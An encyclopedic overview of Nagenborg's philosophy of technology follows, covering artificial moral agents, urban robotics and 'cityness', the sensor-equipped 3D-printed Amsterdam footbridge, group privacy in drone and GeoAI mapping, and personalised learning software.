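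Nagenborg called artificial agents autonomous only in the sense that they can complete a task without direct human interference. This is much weaker than Kant's idea of autonomy, which involves reason and free will. But he expected an agent to do more than produce random results. An agent that searches for scientific literature, for example, should leave out documents that obviously fall short of scientific standards. Such an agent is guided by norms, though not moral ones. He defined an artificial moral agent as an artificial agent guided by norms that humans consider to have moral content.

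Some artificial moral agents have norms they cannot change. Nagenborg gave the fictional example of RoboCop, the film character who cannot override his prime directives, and the real example of German search engines. German law restricts young people's access to pornography, extreme violence and hate speech, and bans some documents altogether. The major search engines had signed a voluntary agreement not to show German users links to banned documents. Nagenborg argued that services such as Google Alerts, which sends users new search results without their direct control, could count as agents, and that the agreement gave them moral norms to follow.

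This does not quite turn every content filter into a moral agent. A school's list of blocked websites is a tool, so it does not count as an agent. A spam filter may act on its own, but few people regard its norms as moral. However, an email service that automatically hides pornographic pictures from children could well qualify. Nagenborg accepted that his own examples were very simple.

Under this definition, whether a system counts as a moral agent depends on what people think of its norms, so it could become one without any change to its code. Censorship software that hid a religious minority's writings would also qualify if people considered those writings immoral. The definition therefore identifies systems that apply somebody's morality, whether or not they behave well.

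This helped Nagenborg, because he wanted to know whose morality the agents would spread. Most of the agents came from rich countries. He worried that agents with fixed norms could become a form of "digital imperialism", in which Western designers impose their values on other cultures. For example, an agent that protects privacy might not suit a society that thinks more in terms of community and values privacy differently.

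He also saw a practical risk that as more online content became suited to agents, people without one might find it harder to use the internet. But he saw possible benefits, since spoken agents on mobile phones could help people who cannot read.

Agents that make their own norms could adapt to each user's culture and so might avoid digital imperialism, but Nagenborg pointed out that "bad users" could also train them to behave unethically. He also asked what such an agent should do when its user considered a task morally necessary but the law forbade it. To answer that, its designers would need to know what makes a norm moral, and he thought this was a good starting point for a dialogue with African philosophy. Africans would then help to decide what people should expect of a moral agent, rather than appearing only as victims of Western technology. He referred to the philosopher Godwin Sogolo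 but did not set out any African account of moral agency.

### Does anyone need them?

Philosophers later disagreed about whether anyone should build artificial moral agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argued that nobody had given a good reason to build them, and that commercial development should stop until someone did. They used a narrower definition than Nagenborg's. An artificial moral agent must be a robot that reasons morally without real-time human input, and its reasoning must go beyond safety and security, which excludes a search engine that leaves out banned links.

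Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguished being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works with vulnerable people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics; its trainers make it safe and reliable. They thought the same approach would work for machines. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They argued that if the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should make machines safe and stop calling them moral.

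Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, replied that the answer depends on the kind of agent and where people use it. They drew on the philosopher James Moor's classification of machines. A kettle can have ethical effects because it can burn someone. A cash machine that pays out the right amount behaves in line with honesty but does not represent honesty. An "explicit ethical agent" represents ethical principles and applies them to new situations. Formosa and Ryan reserved the term "artificial moral agent" for machines at or above this level. By that standard, a filter with a fixed list of banned links is closer to the cash machine.

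One of their examples is a self-driving car that, when it can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. They thought engineers could probably build a simple version already, and left open whether engineers should. Nagenborg and his co-authors thought no law could lay down this kind of rule. So even if some machines need moral principles, lawmakers may have to forbid some that are easiest to program.

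Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, rejected the need for such machines on other grounds. They argued that a machine can select means but not its own ends, and so lacks the autonomy that moral agency requires. Their objection applies to the word "moral" in Nagenborg's definition but hardly affects his concern about whose norms the software enforces.

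### The 2009 volume

*Ethics and Robotics* (Capurro and Nagenborg, 2009) is a 123-page collection of nine chapters. Nagenborg edited it and wrote the introduction with Capurro, but contributed no chapter of his own. Capurro (2009) lists three chapters on war: one by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, one by Jürgen Altmann on arms control, and one by Jutta Weber. Tamburrini wrote on the philosophy of science and, with Edoardo Datteri, on healthcare robots. The other contributors were Peter Asaro, Barbara Becker, Toyoaki Nishida and Capurro himself.

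The emphasis was mostly on how people design and use robots. In his chapter *Ethics and Robotics*, Capurro (2009) wrote that human responsibility was the fundamental issue and that there was no need at the time to discuss whether robots were persons. He thanked Nagenborg, among others, for their discussions during ETHICBOTS. Two years later, citing the volume, he distinguished thinking ethically about robots from trying to make robots think ethically. He called the everyday problems of people and robots "practically more important" than the possibility of moral machines.

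Not every contributor drew the line there. Asaro's chapter has the same title as an article he published in Capurro's journal in 2006. In that article, he argued that robot ethics should cover the ethical systems inside robots as well as the people who design, use and deal with them. But he thought legal theory was often a better guide to responsibility than moral theory, because the practical aim was to stop robots from doing harm and people from unjustly avoiding blame.

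## What has he worked on at Twente?

At Twente, Nagenborg returned to robots, this time asking how they would affect cities. "Urban robotics and responsible urban innovation", published online in 2018 and in print in 2020, considers how people could fit robots into urban space. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, it approaches this from two perspectives. Designers who start with a robot have to ask how people can use it responsibly in a city, which requires some idea of what makes city life good. Nagenborg called these good qualities "cityness" and argued that people should design for them. Planners who start with the city have to ask what problems it has and whether robots could help. He called this use of technology to meet a city's needs "responsible urban innovation".

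Nagenborg suggested involving the people affected and learning from architects who had tried to build for "the many" and not only for a "lucky few". *Urban robotics and responsible urban innovation*, URENIO Watch's short notice of the paper, adds that he focused on urban justice, questioned the concept of the smart city, and considered that robots may not be what cities need. Justice matters here because urban robots often benefit different people from those who have to put up with them.

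He had given a talk with the same title in 2016. In its abstract, Nagenborg asked whether people want cities designed for robots or robots designed for cities, and said he would argue for the latter. He mentioned self-driving cars, which might need traffic lights that communicate with them or their own lanes. He thought people should settle such questions while urban robots were still at an early stage.

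### A robot on the pavement

Suppose a company wants robots to deliver meals along a busy pavement. The robots would be faster if the city gave them a lane and moved the café tables, but then the city would be adapting to them. On Nagenborg's view, the company should build a robot that can cope with the pavement as it is. It would have to slow down for a toddler, leave room for a wheelchair and wait while two neighbours finish talking. The robot must be more than safe, because it could avoid every collision and still make the pavement a worse place to stop and chat.

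Starting from the city leads to different questions. An official might ask which residents have trouble getting food. If they are mostly old people on upper floors, a robot that stops at the front door will not help them much. If they live in a district without shops, the robot might help, but a bus might too.

Chicago has tried such robots. Moe and Andrews (2026), in *Make Room for Robots*, report that more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the city's programme by mid-April 2026. Over a quarter of them also reported incidents, including collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs and pushchairs. The signatories are not a random sample, and their reports don't show how often a delivery goes wrong. But the reports do suggest that some of the burden falls on people who ordered nothing and already find pavements difficult.

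Moe and Andrews think cities can govern many robots with existing rules, such as permits and disability law. They also point to draft international standards under which robots should stand aside and keep a "shy distance" from people. These standards would make robots adapt to pedestrians, as Nagenborg wanted.

In practice, however, the choice in his 2016 question is rarely so clear. A city may have good reasons to change its streets when robots arrive, since a dropped kerb helps wheelchair users as well as robots, and a separate lane might be the best way to keep robots away from pedestrians. "Cityness" also needs more detail before anyone can use it to settle disputes, because a resident who wants quiet and a restaurant owner who wants a lively street may disagree about which qualities are desirable.

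### How urban researchers used the idea

In *Robotics and automation in the city*, Macrorie, Marvin and While (2019) adopted responsible urban innovation as one of four parts of a research agenda. They agreed that designers should start from the needs of cities, and suggested identifying them in "urban living labs", where researchers and residents try things out on site.

But they thought researchers had focused too much on single applications and needed a "whole city" perspective. For example, a city-wide traffic system might partly control driverless cars and let some people pay for privileged access. An official who assessed the cars one at a time could approve each of them and miss this. Similarly, two hundred delivery robots could change who uses a pavement, even though a single robot may be just a curiosity.

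Living labs are a way to find out what residents need, but they could also impose on them. In a chapter of *Technology and the City*, which Nagenborg co-edited, Bart van der Sloot and Marjolein Lanzing studied labs in Singapore, Toronto and Eindhoven. They argued that testing products in public spaces changes the meaning of the public sphere and undermines a foundation of democratic society.

In *Urban robotic experimentation*, While, Marvin and Kovacic (2020) cite Nagenborg only in passing, but their research bears on his second perspective. They conducted 40 interviews on robot trials in San Francisco, Tokyo and Dubai and asked, among other things, whether people were presenting urban problems as ones for robots to solve. They linked food delivery experiments around San Francisco to market opportunities and to the difficulty of the "last mile" to the customer. These are commercial reasons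 for a trial, and they may or may not match what the city needs.

The philosopher Taylor Stone, another of the volume's editors, treated Nagenborg's idea as a question of method. Designers who want a technology to respect people's values first have to find out which values are at stake. In *Design for values and the city*, Stone (2021) proposed six principles for identifying those values and illustrated them with street lighting. He wanted to avoid treating values as already settled, because technology and society change each other. This is plausible, but it makes designing for cityness harder. People who grow up with delivery robots may no longer expect to have the pavement to themselves, and it isn't obvious whether designers should follow the old expectation or the new one.

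### Technology and the City

Nagenborg, Stone and Pieter Vermaas wrote the introduction to *Technology and the City* (2021), which they edited with Margoth González Woge. They argued that philosophers of technology had paid little attention to cities, and that philosophers of the city had not treated technology as a central topic. In their view, the last widely recognised book on cities by a prominent philosopher of technology was Lewis Mumford's *The City in History* (1961).

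The editors made an exception for recent debates on smart cities, but thought that even these took the older technology of cities for granted. Buildings, sewers and streetlights are technologies too, so a sensor on a lamp post does not bring technology to a place that had none. The editors accepted that people may criticise smart technologies and even reject them, but thought that being technology was not a sufficient reason to do so.

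The gap may be a little narrower than the editors suggested. Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), one of the best-known essays in the field, discusses highway overpasses on Long Island that Winner thought were designed to serve racist aims. But that essay is about artefacts in general, and the editors wanted philosophers to study the city itself.

The volume has twenty chapters after the introduction, none by Nagenborg, on subjects from policing to bicycle sharing in China. One chapter, by Mark Thomas Young, questions the emphasis on breakdowns that also appeared in the 2010 journal issue on cities. Young grants that breakdowns teach people something about infrastructure, but he argues that philosophers who focus on them overlook the everyday work of maintenance and repair, which is done by people to whom the infrastructure is always visible.

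### The bridge that counted footsteps

Nagenborg had a chance to study an urban technology while it was being developed in BRIDE (Bridging Data in the Built Environment), which he co-led from 2018. The Dutch research council NWO funded the project with €476,000 until 2023. According to the University of Twente's *Project Bride* page, the project aimed to explore the role of smart infrastructure in making public space. The researchers used "research through design", learning about a question by making something, and they too worked with the concept of cityness.

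They studied a steel footbridge that the Dutch company MX3D had 3D-printed with robotic arms. It was installed in Amsterdam's red-light district in summer 2021 and stayed for two years. According to Ingenia's *3D printing a bridge with a twin*, it had more than 100 sensors to measure loads, wind, air quality and other things. It also had cameras. Software reduced the people in the footage to moving skeletons, and the team planned to keep only this anonymised version in long-term storage. The team dropped an earlier plan for microphones.

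Before the bridge was in place, Cammers-Goodwin and Nagenborg, in *From Footsteps to Data to Art* (2020), asked how knowing about the sensors would change people's relation to it. They used postphenomenology, an approach that studies how particular technologies shape what people perceive and do. Its main figures are Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who distinguished four relations between people, technology and the world:

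- **Embodiment:** people perceive the world through the technology, as with glasses.
- **Hermeneutic:** people read the technology to learn about the world, as with a map.
- **Alterity:** people deal with the technology as something like another being, as with a vending machine.
- **Background:** the technology shapes people's surroundings without their attending to it, as with air conditioning.

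Most people cross a bridge without thinking about it. At a design fair in Eindhoven, visitors could see the bridge's sensor readings on tablets, and some played with it by jumping on the deck or banging the rails to make the graphs spike. Cammers-Goodwin and Nagenborg thought that people who knew about the sensors might also treat the bridge as a surveillance device to avoid, or learn to read their surroundings through its data.

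They also held a workshop with thirteen people in Enschede. Of the twelve who answered, ten wanted to know that the bridge was collecting data, and ten thought they had a right to know why. But five thought they had no right to see the data, and a common worry was that everyone else would have access as well. Seven felt strongly that people should have another route without sensors. The group was small, and none of them had seen the bridge in person. Residents near the canal, who also knew about the sensors, were more worried about crowds of tourists.

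The participants then tried to design a way of informing people. Their favourite was a touchscreen at each end of the bridge, though someone pointed out that it wouldn't help blind people. One group wanted to make sure nobody crossed without consenting, and came up with a form that people would have to hand in to the government first. Others replied that this might be worse than the sensors. They had a point, since a signed form would record who had crossed, while the bridge was supposed to collect anonymous data.

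Sources disagree about the value of that anonymity. The CICES article *3D Printing* mentions a sign telling people about the data collection and says that the videos raise no privacy issues because the software converts the images automatically. In *Making Data Visible in Public Space* (2021), Cammers-Goodwin and van Stralen warned that better machine learning might identify people by their weight and way of walking, or that someone could combine the bridge data with other records, such as metro cards. They also noted that EU data protection law does not cover anonymous data, so nobody has to tell passers-by about it. In their survey of 32 people, 88% wanted to find out on site what the data was for.

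Nagenborg and twelve others wrote the paper on the results, *Operational data collection and analysis for a smart 3D-printed footbridge* (Reynolds, Glashier and colleagues, 2025). They found that they could separate the effect of people's weight on the bridge from that of temperature, which makes steel expand and contract. They could also turn the camera images into anonymous coordinates and match these to the loads and strains in the bridge. They used correlation, a measure of how closely two signals rise and fall together, to tell walking from running and from "heel-drops", in which someone comes down hard on their heels.

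These findings show that a bridge can record what people are doing in some detail, which most people would not expect. They don't show that anyone could recognise an individual. The researchers planned to release the data publicly, but according to the undated entry for Cameron, Tessier and colleagues' *Data Archive from the MX3D Bridge in Amsterdam*, an administrative block was delaying the release.

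### Maps that harm people they do not name

Anonymity helps even less when the harm is to a group. Suppose an aid agency uses drone images to count the tents in a refugee camp, so that it knows how much water to send. The map contains no names or faces. But if most people in the camp belong to one ethnic group, a militia that obtains the map learns where to find them without needing to know who anyone is.

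Researchers call such data "demographically identifiable information". Asking for consent doesn't fully solve the problem, because a family that agrees to be on the map also exposes its neighbours. The agency could blur the locations, delay publication or restrict access, but each makes the map less useful to other aid workers. Nagenborg discussed a similar problem under informational privacy, where information does harm by moving from one setting to another, but here the information is about a group.

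GeoAI, which is artificial intelligence applied to maps, satellite images and other location data, makes this kind of mapping much cheaper. A program can learn to recognise poor neighbourhoods from features such as small roofs and narrow, irregular lanes, and then search a whole country for them. A government could use the result to plan water pipes or evictions. The program may also be wrong, and residents may never learn that it has labelled their street a slum.

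Leaving a neighbourhood off the map can hurt its residents too, since officials may not build clinics or drains for people they have not counted. This is a strong reason against refusing to collect the data. The title of a 2025 *Nature Cities* article on infrastructure in informal settlements calls for "data-rich, action-oriented" and "ethical" research. Nagenborg is one of the article's twenty authors, most of whom are listed alphabetically.

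Two doctoral theses at Twente address these problems more directly. I. O. Oluoch (2025) wrote on a framework for the responsible and accountable mapping of deprived urban areas, and B. K. Masinde (2026) wrote on protecting demographically identifiable information in humanitarian work. The University of Twente lists both on Nagenborg's profile but does not give his role in either. His involvement is clearer in "Do no harm: Ethics for Drone Data Projects" (2025), which he wrote with Masinde and two others, according to the university's Dutch profile.

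### Relations and design

In 2026 Nagenborg also published on the theory behind this work. "Relationality in the Philosophy of Technology", which he wrote with B. de Boer, A. Puzio and J. P. Bergen, is about the differences between postphenomenology, actor-network theory and new materialism. These are easy to confuse because all three reject the idea that people and technologies start out separate and only later affect each other.

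The Amsterdam bridge illustrates how they differ. A postphenomenologist would start with someone crossing it and ask how the sensors change that person's experience. Actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped develop, describes people and things in the same terms, as actors that affect one another. A researcher using it would trace the connections between the printer, the city's permits, the servers and the pedestrians, without treating the pedestrians as special. New materialists stress that matter itself is active, and might look at how the steel bends and warms.

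The choice matters for ethics. Postphenomenologists can easily describe how the bridge affects a passer-by, but may overlook the companies and officials behind it. Actor-network theorists can include them, but critics have long objected that treating people and things alike makes it hard to say who is responsible.

Nagenborg wrote the other 2026 piece, "Building Bridges", alone. It is a chapter on empirical philosophy and research through design, the two methods that BRIDE combined. Empirical philosophers study actual practices and technologies instead of reasoning about technology in general. The Enschede workshop shows what design can add. The participants could all have agreed that consent is important, but the trouble with it became obvious only when one group tried to build a consent system for a bridge. A weakness of the method is that researchers may not learn much about ordinary bridges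 from a single, unusual one.

He has also worked on how designers deal with ethics. "Moral Engagement in Design", a paper that TU Delft lists under his name, mentions gendered toys and public benches that prevent people from sleeping. Its abstract attributes such designs to design methods that lack a proper basis for ethical reflection. That may be true of the toys, but a city that orders a bench with armrests in the middle often wants to keep homeless people off it, and a designer with better methods would still have to persuade the city or turn down the job.

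### Generative AI and superintelligence

Nagenborg's University of Twente profile also lists a 2026 doctoral thesis by I. H. Rust, "Human critical thinking and creativity and the rise of the ASI-God". ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The profile does not give Nagenborg's role in the thesis, and the views in it are Rust's. Likewise, the views in the master's thesis on generative AI in film that Nagenborg supervised are the student's.

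An earlier paper, which he wrote with Iris Huis in 't Veld in 2019, is closer to current debates about AI in schools. It discusses personalised learning systems, which predict what each student needs and adjust the teaching to fit. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they thought that people often praised such technology for what it would do for school systems, without understanding how it would affect students. They compared what "personal" means in educational philosophy with what it means in the software. A program that picks a student's next exercise based on her past mistakes is personal in one sense, but she may have had no say in what she is learning or why.
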